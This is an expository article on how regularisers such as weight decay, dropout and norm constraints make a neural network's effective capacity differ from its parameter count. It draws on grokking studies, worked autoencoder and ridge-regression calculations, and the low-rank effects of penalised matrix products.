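# Nominal and effective capacity in neural networks under weight decay, dropout and norm constraints

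## Parameter count, effective capacity and regularisers

The nominal capacity of a neural network is what it could represent given its architecture alone, and researchers usually measure it by the number of parameters. Its effective capacity is what a network of that architecture does store or represent under a stated training procedure. The two can differ greatly. A network with spare parameters may leave out most of the features it could represent, or learn a compact algorithm even though it has room for a large lookup table, and its size does not explain why. A likely cause is the regulariser, meaning any part of the training procedure that favours simpler solutions, commonly weight decay, dropout or a norm constraint.

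A network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has an adjustable number called its weight, and the parameters are all the weights plus a few constant offsets. The width of a layer is the number of units in it. Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. At each training step, an optimiser computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones; at the extreme, it has memorised the training answers. Practitioners adopted regularisers largely to prevent overfitting.

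### Large networks with small solutions

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that adds two numbers modulo 113 (it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113). Based on its layer sizes, the network has roughly 227,000 parameters. Its training set held about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs, so it had about 59 parameters per training example. A list of the answers to those examples would take only about 26,000 bits.

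The trained network computes the answer rather than relying on such a list. It places each number on a circle, adds the two angles with trigonometric identities and gets the answer from their sum. The numbers could wind round the circle at 56 distinct frequencies, but the network uses only five, although its parameter count does not require it to use so few. The matrix that turns its 512 hidden units into scores for the 113 answers could use 113 independent directions, but ten, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, describe it almost exactly. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything outside the five frequencies from the output, the already tiny loss fell by 70%.

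In the main experiment of *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fit a curve through four points using a network with 200 hidden ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. The network fitted the points within about 450 epochs, while its units still pointed in widely scattered directions. Weight decay then shrank the units until about epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the remaining units had gathered into tight groups. Units that share a direction compute proportional outputs, so each group acts as one unit and the wide network behaves like a much narrower one. Xu and colleagues call this condensation. It does not always find the smallest description, since with other target curves the network kept more directions than the target needed.

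### Four ways to measure capacity

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, put the distinction formally. Representational capacity, their term for nominal capacity, is the set of functions a model can express with some setting of its parameters. Effective capacity belongs to a learning algorithm A, which means the model and the training procedure together:

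EC(A) = { h : h ∈ A(D) for some data set D }

The effective capacity of a learning algorithm A is the set of functions h that training can reach on at least one data set. Changing the strength of weight decay or the number of epochs changes A and may change the set, even though the architecture stays the same. More loosely, the term also covers what one trained network has learned from one data set, such as the five frequencies above.

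"Capacity" also depends on what one counts, and different counts can disagree. One can count the functions a network could represent. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can assign any labels to n examples of d numbers each. For the addition task, with each pair written as 226 zeros and ones, this network needs fewer than 8,000 parameters.

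Capacity can also be measured in bits stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They define this capacity for a learning algorithm, so it is an effective capacity in the sense used above. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the memory each parameter used but raised average storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, and Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 for small transformers fitted to random labels. These rates transfer only roughly between set-ups, but even the lowest would let the addition network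 store nearly seven times the bits in its training answers.

One can also count features, the separate properties of the input that a network represents. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition, so width does not cap the number of features.

The last measure is the rank a weight matrix uses. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along different directions, and these factors are its singular values, σᵢ. With pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ for each one's share of the total, the effective rank is

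erank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

A matrix with ten equal singular values and the rest at zero has an effective rank of 10, whatever its size. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a variant of weight decay that targets effective rank to a language model with 257 million parameters. At one strength, the average effective rank fell by a factor of 2.17, while the loss on held-out text rose by only 1.10%. Measured by effective rank, the model lost more than half its capacity, although its parameter count did not change. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ordinary weight decay also lowers effective rank, but that too much of it collapses the weights altogether.

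### The L2 penalty and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Write θ for the weights, f for the loss, ∇f for its gradient and α for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ is then

θ ← (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ)

An L2 penalty changes the loss instead. Training minimises f(θ) + (λ′/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. The gradient of the extra term is λ′θ, which gives

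θ ← θ − α(∇f(θ) + λ′θ) = (1 − αλ′)θ − α∇f(θ)

The two rules are the same whenever λ = αλ′, and for that reason many software libraries and papers use the names interchangeably.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equality fails for Adam, a widely used optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other. With an L2 penalty the steps are

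g = ∇f(θ) + λθ

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − α m/(√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages remember, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a correction to m and v that matters only early in training is left out. The penalty enters through g, so Adam divides the pull towards zero by √v along with everything else. Loshchilov and Hutter's alternative, AdamW, computes m and v from ∇f alone and applies the decay separately. In the form that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give, the last line becomes

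θ ← θ − α m/(√v + ε) − αλθ

If two weights are equal in size but one typically has gradients a hundred times larger, Adam with an L2 penalty pulls that weight towards zero about a hundred times less strongly than the other, whereas AdamW shrinks both by the same fraction. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty coefficient λ′ makes L2 regularisation equivalent to decoupled decay when an optimiser rescales gradients unevenly, and on image classification AdamW reduced test error by about 15% in relative terms. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) further limits the equivalence to plain gradient descent without momentum (a running average of past gradients).

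This means that values of λ from different papers can't be compared directly. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so each step removed 0.1% of every weight, and a weight with no gradient would halve in about 700 steps. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses the L2 form inside Adam with λ = 0.001, and reports that the choice of form affects its results. Weight decay also does more than limit capacity. Han and colleagues note that in language-model training, where 0.1 is the usual default and the model often sees each text once, weight decay now mainly keeps optimisation stable and helps it converge.

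### Dropout, norm constraints and implicit regularisation

Dropout sets a new random fraction of a layer's units to zero at each training step and is normally switched off once training ends. At a rate of 10%, a layer of 512 units loses about 51 of them at each step. A feature that depends on a single unit is therefore missing from about a tenth of the training steps, so the loss favours solutions that spread the feature over several units. Dropout removes no parameters and does not directly penalise large weights. Xu and colleagues note from earlier work that it can also produce condensation, even from large initial weights that would otherwise leave the units' directions almost unchanged.

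A norm constraint keeps the weight norm at or below a set value R. This is usually done by taking an ordinary training step and then, if the norm exceeds R, multiplying all the weights by R/‖θ‖. Zhang and colleagues describe weight decay as equivalent to such a constraint, with the radius depending on the amount of decay. The equivalence applies at most to where training ends up, because decay acts from the first step while a constraint has no effect until the weights reach the boundary. Some constraints are stricter than a cap on the total norm. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) fixes every singular value of two matrices in a transformer's attention layers at exactly 1, so weight decay cannot shrink those matrices.

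Implicit regularisation is a tendency towards simple solutions that comes from the optimiser or the initial weights rather than from an explicit penalty. Zhang and colleagues give the standard example of linear models, in which gradient descent converges to a solution with small norm even though the loss does not penalise the norm. Small initial weights have a comparable effect in the networks that Xu and colleagues study, where they lead to condensation without any weight decay but also slow training. A network trained with λ set to zero is therefore still regularised implicitly.

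### Grokking, and the question of what is scarce

Many experiments on effective capacity use grokking, a delayed form of learning that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported in *Grokking*. The most common task is to complete the table of a + b modulo a prime number, with each number given as an arbitrary symbol that doesn't indicate its size or order. The network trains on a random part of the table and is tested on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reaches 100% while test accuracy stays low, so the network has memorised its examples. Much later, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% while training accuracy stays at 100%. In the run of Nanda and colleagues, with 30% of the table and λ = 1, memorisation took about 1,400 epochs and generalisation came after about 10,000. The circular algorithm had been forming in between, while test accuracy was still low, and the late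 jump coincided with a sharp fall in the weight norm.

Weight decay clearly affects grokking. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed for generalisation compared with most other interventions, and Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some regulariser. Yet Power and colleagues' best-known run, on division modulo 97, used no weight decay. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while its test accuracy took close to a million. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports slow generalisation at zero decay and success within 6,000 steps at λ = 1 or 2 for addition modulo 97. The cause remains in dispute. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) list five proposed explanations in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, including the slow shrinking of the weight norm and a competition won by the mechanism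 that produces more output for a given norm.

Some studies suggest that a shortage of parameters drives generalisation. Morris and colleagues found that language models memorise text until their capacity fills, and only then begin to replace stored samples with general patterns. A shortage cannot fully explain generalisation in modular addition, because the network of Nanda and colleagues had spare capacity by any of the measured rates. Song and Ye likewise found small transformers that generalised at once although their estimated capacity exceeded the size of the data. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs of addition modulo 23 with network size held fixed and only learning rate and weight decay varied. Depending on those two settings, the network memorised, grokked, fitted the data and then lost the fit, or never fitted the data.

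When a learned structure looks like the product of scarcity, the scarce resource may be parameters, weight norm (limited by weight decay and norm constraints) or reliable units (limited by dropout). The finished network can look much the same in each case, with few features, low rank and a compact algorithm, so it may be hard to tell from the network alone which resource was scarce.

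## How a parameter shortage and a regularisation limit can be told apart

If a network ran short of parameters, a larger one trained in the same way would keep more features or learn a different solution. If the regulariser was the limit, the same network would behave differently with less regularisation. A result is therefore parameter-limited if it changes when researchers add parameters but persists when they remove the regulariser. It is regularisation-limited if it changes when they weaken or remove the regulariser but persists when they add parameters.

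A result from one width and one value of λ can't distinguish a parameter shortage from a regularisation limit, because it includes no comparison across widths or values of λ. For example, Nanda and colleagues' addition network used five frequencies at one width and λ = 1. That run alone doesn't show whether weight decay, implicit regularisation or the data kept the number at five.

The presence of units that each respond to several unrelated features does not by itself show that a network has too few units. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, such units also appear when the features' directions are all perpendicular but do not line up with individual units. For example, two features can share two units in this way without overlapping.

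### Width against regulariser strength

Varying both network width and regulariser strength can help tell a parameter shortage from a regularisation limit. A width sweep trains the same architecture at several widths with the other settings controlled, and a regulariser sweep trains one size of network at several strengths, including zero. Training every width at every strength gives a grid. The smallest useful grid has four cells: the original network and a wider one, each trained with and without the regulariser. For dropout, the second axis is the dropout rate. For a norm constraint, it is the cap R, and removing the constraint means setting R too high for the weights to reach.

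Four explanations predict different outcomes, compared with the original network:

| Explanation | Wider, same λ | Same width, λ = 0 | Wider, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-limited | changes | no change | changes |
| Regularisation-limited | no change | changes | changes |
| Both at once | partial change or none | partial change or none | larger change |
| Neither (optimisation or data) | no change | no change | no change |

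The last column is needed because the two limits can coincide. Suppose a network has room for nine features and its penalty also permits nine. Neither widening the network nor removing the penalty would help on its own, so someone who tried one change at a time would conclude that neither width nor the penalty mattered.

The bottom row is an idealisation, since obstacles in optimisation can easily look like a shortage of parameters. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia language models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights.) One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes some runs learned it and others never did, while at 160 million and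 410 million parameters all ten runs did. The smaller models therefore had enough parameters for the task, even though the results look like a size threshold.

Baherwani and colleagues took weights saved just before a model acquired a skill and imposed the attention patterns from the same model's next save. An attention pattern sets how much each position in a text draws on each earlier position. Imposing the later patterns recovered most of the missing performance without adding parameters. The obstacle was learning the patterns, which larger models do sooner and more reliably. Width can therefore change a result when the number of training steps is fixed, even if the smaller network has enough capacity.

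Changing the training data can also make up for a smaller model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% questions, most runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test because they failed to answer in the right format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level with only 10% questions. Comparing the two models only at 10% would suggest that the smaller one lacked parameters, but adding more questions had much the same effect as using the larger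 model. The models also differed in training length, with five epochs for the larger and two for the smaller, which weakens the comparison.

### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation uses the data and architecture from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, in which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a version of the model at many widths and decay strengths.

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The one considered here takes the values of 100 features, compresses them to m numbers with a matrix, expands them again with the transpose of that matrix, and applies a ReLU. Its width is m, and its weights are tied because both steps use the same matrix. Each feature has its own weight vector of m numbers. If the network keeps these vectors perpendicular, features never interfere with one another, and at most m of them can have a nonzero vector.

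Feature i is active with probability pᵢ = 0.3/i, so feature 1 appears in 30% of inputs and feature 10 in 3%. When active, its strength is uniform on (0, 2), and the mean square of such a number is 4/3. Let s be the squared norm of the feature's weight vector. Compression and expansion each apply that vector once, so the network outputs s times the true value. At s = 1 the reconstruction is perfect, and at s = 0 the network has dropped the feature. The ReLU has no effect because no value is negative. With an L2 penalty of λ times the squared norm (without the factor of one half used earlier), the feature's expected cost is

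cost = (4/3)pᵢ(1 − s)² + λs

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

−(8/3)pᵢ(1 − s) + λ = 0

s = 1 − 3λ/(8pᵢ)

or s = 0 if that number is negative. For a rare feature, even a very small weight vector adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, so the cheapest choice is to have no vector at all.

At λ = 0.08 the formula becomes s = 1 − 0.03/pᵢ, which is 1 − i/10. Features 1 to 9 survive with s = 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, and feature 10 lands exactly on zero. The width enters only as a cap. Keeping feature i lowers the total cost by (4/3)pᵢs², which is greatest for the most frequent features, so a network with too little width for all nine keeps those at the front of the list. The number of features kept is then:

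| Width | λ = 0.16 | λ = 0.08 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 100 |

At width 5 and λ = 0.08, the feature count is parameter-limited because it rises from five to nine at width 20 but stays at five when λ is reduced to zero. At width 20 and the same λ, it is regularisation-limited because width 100 still gives nine features, while λ = 0 gives twenty. At width 9 the two limits coincide, and the count rises only if both width and λ change. The labels therefore describe a result at particular settings, and any of the first three labels can apply to the same architecture on the same data.

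A network of width 9 with no penalty and a network of width 100 with λ = 0.08 both keep nine features, the first because of its width and the second because of the penalty. They differ in the size s of those features. Limiting the width leaves the remaining features at full size, s = 1, while the penalty shrinks all of them, to 0.9 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 9. In a network of width 5 with λ = 0.08, the width limits the number of features to five and the penalty shrinks them to sizes from 0.9 down to 0.5.

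The total reconstruction error does not show this difference. A network of width 5 with no penalty represents five features at full size and has an expected squared error of 1.16, while one of width 20 with λ = 0.08 represents nine shrunken features and has an error of 1.12. The error and the feature count can also lead to different conclusions about what limits a network. At width 5 and λ = 0.08, the error is 1.22. Widening the network to 20 lowers it to 1.12, removing the penalty lowers it to 1.16, and doing both lowers it to 0.64. This network is parameter-limited by feature count but limited by both its parameters and the penalty when measured by error, so an experimenter has to choose the measure before asking what limits the network.

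Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that the cut-off and the shrinkage occur generally in autoencoders without a ReLU. With an L2 penalty on both steps, the best solution keeps at most as many directions as the width allows, and only those whose strength in the data, σ², exceeds λ. It scales each one it keeps by 1 − λ/σ². Tying the weights does not make the best solution worse here, because the penalty makes the two matrices transposes of each other even when they are free to differ.

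The assumption that the vectors are perpendicular is stronger. It is least safe at small λ, where training may produce superposition. A network of width 20 at λ = 0 could then represent more than twenty features.

### Controls for a fair test

Real grids are harder to interpret because width and λ both affect training in ways that have little to do with how many features the network can represent. A fair test requires retuning the learning rate, training to convergence, using several seeds, including λ = 0 and logging the weight norm.

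A learning rate that suits one cell of the grid may work poorly for another. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that unequal tuning had inflated the advantage of new optimisers over AdamW. Published speedups ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but against well-tuned AdamW the speedup was only 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons in small experiments. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, first estimated that transformers took 2.18 times as long as simpler networks to go from memorising to generalising. After they corrected the transformer's learning rate and weight decay, the ratio fell to 1.11.

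Retuning needs care, though, because AdamW's decay per step is αλ, the product of the learning rate and the weight decay coefficient. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the weight norm settles at a level proportional to √(α/λ). Halving α at a fixed λ therefore halves the decay per step and lowers the settled norm by about 29%. Searching over α and λ together and reporting both is safer. Even then, removing weight decay changes the size of each update relative to the weights (the effective learning rate), so a different result at λ = 0 need not mean a different capacity.

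The same value of λ also exerts different pressure at different widths. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the scale of each layer's output steady as the network widens. Its measurements imply that, with AdamW and a learning rate inversely proportional to width, λ should grow as the square root of width. Kosson and colleagues get good results by holding the product of the learning rate α and λ constant, which makes λ grow in proportion to width. For a network four times as wide, the first rule doubles λ and the second quadruples it. Sweeping the full range of regulariser settings at each width avoids this choice, because the experimenter can compare whole curves. The λ = 0 column needs no matching rule, which is one good reason to include it.

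In their comparison of activation functions, Manir and Rupa changed several settings at once, so the cause of their results is unclear. They trained four-layer networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, in two configurations. None of five seeds generalised at width 256, λ = 0.002 and a learning rate of 0.01. All five did at width 512, λ = 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.03. Manir and Rupa attribute the failures to weight decay too strong for the network's capacity. That may be right, but the extra width or the higher learning rate would explain the results equally well. Even the size of the change in regularisation is ambiguous, because λ fell by 75% while αλ, its product with the learning rate, fell by only 25%. Testing width 256 with the weaker decay and width 512 with the stronger would have helped to separate the causes.

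Training to convergence matters because a short run can also drop features. Nguyen (2021), in *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens*, derived the course of training for a very wide autoencoder much like the one above. One simulation used 10,000 hidden units, no penalty, and data with 60 strong directions and 140 weak ones. After 500 steps the network had learned the strong directions and almost none of the weak ones. By Nguyen's formula, the weak directions had reached about 5% of their final squared size and would pass half of it only near step 1,950. Stopping at step 500 would therefore have produced what looked like a parameter shortage, because the strong directions were already at full size, as they would be in a narrower network.

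A fixed training budget is no safeguard, because cells learn at different speeds. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), most runs that looked blocked at 20,000 steps had succeeded by 30,000. Rankings can also reverse. Wen and colleagues saw optimisers change places late in training as the learning rate fell. A practical check is to train the slowest cells well beyond the point where the others have finished, and to record any that still fail as unfinished.

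Several seeds are necessary because success can depend partly on luck. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40, using hundreds of seeds and varying width and depth separately. The results clustered into successes and failures. Successful runs first appeared at two attention heads per layer in the width sweep and at three layers in the depth sweep, but the typical run succeeded only in larger models. With one run per size, a researcher would probably have overestimated the capacity the task needs. One-layer models failed at every width, although they added perfectly at the lengths they had trained on. A width sweep therefore cannot rule out a shortage of depth.

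The report should also include failed seeds. Four of the five seeds for Manir and Rupa's two-layer networks generalised, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised by step 400,000. The average delay of 72,000 steps excludes the failed seed and describes none of the other four well.

Logging the weight norm during training makes it possible to check whether the regulariser affected the weights. If λ doubles and the norm barely moves, the sweep has hardly tested the regularisation limit. Under a norm constraint, the log shows whether the weights ever reached the cap. The total norm can mislead in networks with LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, because weights that feed into this step can grow or shrink with little effect on the output. Truong and colleagues found that in a small transformer with LayerNorm, the informative norm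 was that of the final matrix, which turns activations into scores for the possible answers.

Implicit regularisation remains at λ = 0, so a solution that stays compact there is only weak evidence of a parameter shortage. The evidence is stronger if a wider network, also trained at λ = 0, gives a less compact solution. If the solution is compact at every width, the next things to vary are the initial weights, the optimiser and the data.

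## Theory: what a penalty on the weights takes away

A regulariser sweep can show that a penalty limits a network without showing what the penalty removes. For simple models, we can derive this mathematically, and the result depends on how the weights enter the function. In linear regression, an L2 penalty shrinks the weights in every direction but removes no direction completely. When the function contains a product of two weight matrices, the same penalty removes weak directions altogether, much as a narrower layer would.

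### Ridge regression and effective degrees of freedom

Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of p input features. Let the matrix X hold the features of n training examples, y their outputs and β the p weights. Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty, so it minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

Setting the gradient to zero gives

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. Now split X into its singular values dⱼ and the perpendicular unit vectors uⱼ that go with them, each with one entry per training example. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, writes the fitted outputs as

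Xβ = Σⱼ [dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ)] (uⱼᵀy) uⱼ

The number uⱼᵀy is the amount of y that lies along uⱼ. The model reproduces the fraction of this amount given in square brackets, which is 1 without a penalty and less than 1 with one.

The effective degrees of freedom measure how strongly the fitted outputs respond to the data. Raise one training output slightly, note how far the model's own fit for that example rises, and add up these responses over all the examples. For ridge regression the total is the sum of the fractions:

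df(λ) = Σⱼ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ)

At λ = 0 every fraction is 1, so ordinary regression with p independent features has p degrees of freedom, as *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) notes. For a model with four parameters and squared singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, the fractions are:

| d² | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
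| 1 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.091 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Total | 4 | 3.40 | 2.49 | 1.51 |

At λ = 1 the model has four parameters but only about 2.49 effective ones. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that a direction counts as about one parameter if its squared singular value is far above λ, and as about zero if it is far below.

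Extra parameters therefore add little if they bring only weak directions. Ten more directions with d² = 0.01 each would add ten degrees of freedom at λ = 0, but only about 0.1 in total at λ = 1. A single new direction with d² = 100 would still add 0.99 at λ = 1. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to financial models with more parameters than observations, which can behave like low-dimensional models under ridge regression.

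Using a smaller model limits the fit differently from penalizing the weights. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) compares ridge regression with principal component regression, which fits only a chosen number of the strongest directions, so its fractions are 1 for those directions and 0 for the rest. Principal component regression with two directions has two degrees of freedom, whereas ridge regression at λ = 1 has 2.49 spread over four directions. Two models can therefore have similar degrees of freedom and still represent the data quite differently.

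Dropout has a related effect in linear regression. Hastie considers a version that sets each input to zero with probability φ and multiplies the surviving inputs by 1/(1 − φ), which keeps their average unchanged. Averaged over the random choices, the squared error gains the term

[φ/(1 − φ)] Σⱼ ‖xⱼ‖² βⱼ²

where xⱼ lists the values of feature j across the training examples. This is a ridge penalty that is heavier on features with larger values. If the features are uncorrelated, every fraction works out at 1 − φ, so dropout at a rate of 10% removes exactly 10% of the degrees of freedom. Correlated features behave less evenly. For two features of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, the same dropout rate keeps 94% of what they have in common but only 47% of the difference between them. Dropout thus favours information that several inputs share. The calculation covers a linear model with dropout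 on its inputs, so it is only a guide to what happens in deep networks.

### Two matrices that multiply each other

Ridge regression penalises weights that act directly on the data. Networks often contain weights that matter only through their product, which changes the effect of the penalty. For example, suppose two weights a and b enter the function only as w = ab, and the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²). For a given w, the penalty is smallest when |a| = |b|, where it equals λ|w|, so a quadratic penalty on the factors becomes a linear penalty on the size of the product.

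The difference matters most for small values. A quadratic penalty on w pulls it towards zero with a force proportional to w, so the pull fades as w shrinks. A linear penalty pulls with the same force λ however small w gets. If the data pull the other way with a force weaker than λ, the product ends at exactly zero.

The same argument works for matrices. Let W = ABᵀ, and let sᵢ be the singular values of W. Their sum is the nuclear norm, ‖W‖\*. Write W = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors. Then

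‖W‖\* = tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖UᵀA‖ ‖VᵀB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a matrix's norm, and the third because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² is never negative. Choosing A = U√S and B = V√S turns all three into equalities, since each matrix then has a squared norm of Σᵢsᵢ. The cheapest way to build W therefore costs

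min (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = λ‖W‖\*

An L2 penalty on the two factors is thus a nuclear-norm penalty on their product.

Suppose the matrix to fit, M, has singular values 5, 2 and 0.5, and training minimises ½‖W − M‖² plus the penalty at λ = 1. The best W keeps the singular directions of M, so each singular value s of M can be treated separately. The corresponding singular value of W is the w ≥ 0 that minimises ½(w − s)² + λw, which is s − λ, or zero if that is negative. The values 5, 2 and 0.5 become 4, 1 and 0.

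| Limit on W | Singular values | Rank | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 2, 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| L2 penalty on W itself, λ = 1 | 2.5, 1, 0.25 | 3 | 7.31 |
| L2 penalty on A and B, λ = 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Rank of at most 2 | 5, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the parameter-limited case, in which A and B have only two columns each, so W cannot have a rank above 2. As in the autoencoder example, the limit on size leaves the remaining singular values unchanged, while the penalty shrinks them, here by 1 each. The penalty has this effect whenever A and B have at least two columns each.

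Earlier work had shown that the two penalties are equal at the best solution. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, extended this result by proving that every local minimum of the L2-penalised loss is also a local minimum of the loss with the nuclear-norm penalty, among matrices whose rank the factors can reach. Their proof holds for any differentiable loss, not only the squared error used above.

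They also showed that the two penalties become equal during training, well before it converges. Consider gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. The loss changes AᵀA and BᵀB by the same amount, so its effect on their difference cancels and only the decay is left:

AᵀA − BᵀB = e^(−2λt) × (its value at the start)

When the difference is zero, the L2 penalty equals the nuclear norm of the product. The proof requires the weights to stay bounded. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the difference does not shrink. In a simulation with two 5-by-5 matrices, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the gap between the two penalties closed exponentially for every λ tested except zero.

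Kobayashi and colleagues apply the theory mainly to the attention layers of transformers. The query and key matrices determine the attention pattern only through their product, and the value and output-projection matrices also act as a product. The theory therefore predicts that weight decay lowers the rank of both products, and the researchers measured lower ranks in trained models.

### ReLU units that merge

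A ReLU unit also contains a product. Let v be the vector of its incoming weights, including the constant offset, and a its outgoing weight. Doubling v and halving a leaves the unit's contribution to the output unchanged. By the same argument as for two numbers, the smallest L2 penalty for a unit that makes this contribution is λ|a|‖v‖. We call |a|‖v‖ the unit's amplitude, so in a two-layer network the L2 penalty amounts to a linear penalty on the sum of the amplitudes.

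The penalty favours units that share a direction. If two units have positive outgoing weights and are active on exactly the same training examples, they can be merged without changing the outputs on those examples. The merged unit's vector is the sum of the two direction vectors, each scaled by its unit's amplitude. If both amplitudes are 1 and the directions differ by 60 degrees, the penalty is 2λ for the two units and about 1.73λ for the merged unit. If the directions are the same, merging leaves the penalty unchanged. The best solution may therefore contain many parallel units, but not units that differ in direction and are active on the same examples.

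This argument concerns the best solution. Xu and colleagues instead follow the training of a two-layer ReLU network with one input and large initial weights, and explain how scattered units come to align. Weight decay can't turn a unit by itself, because it shortens the unit's vector without changing the direction. It acts through the training error. Decay keeps reducing the outputs while the gradient restores them, and the balance between the two leaves a small error

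e ≈ −λ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where K, the tangent kernel, records how much a gradient step on one training example changes the output on each of the others. As the weights shrink, K shrinks roughly as e^(−2λt), so the remaining error grows. Each unit then turns towards a nearby direction in which its output would reduce this error most.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with n training examples, there are at most 4n such candidate directions at any moment, regardless of the number of units. Their curve-fitting experiment had four training points, so the limit was 16, and the surviving units gathered into two groups. They also proved that the spread of a group shrinks exponentially once its units are close enough to a candidate direction that is moving slowly.

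The alignment theorem assumes that each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, that its group stays active on the same training examples, and that the attraction stays above a minimum strength. Xu and colleagues' simulations look consistent with this picture, but the proofs do not show that every network reaches such a state. A transformer experiment by the same team gives some support beyond two layers, although it varied weight decay rather than width. The rows of the query and key matrices aligned at λ = 0.8, and accuracy on unseen combinations was much higher than at λ = 0.

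### Weight size instead of weight count

Norm-based theory is instead about how well a network that fits its training data will do on new data. Older guarantees depended on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the known bounds on this dimension grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. This leaves no useful guarantee for networks with more parameters than training examples, although such networks often work well.

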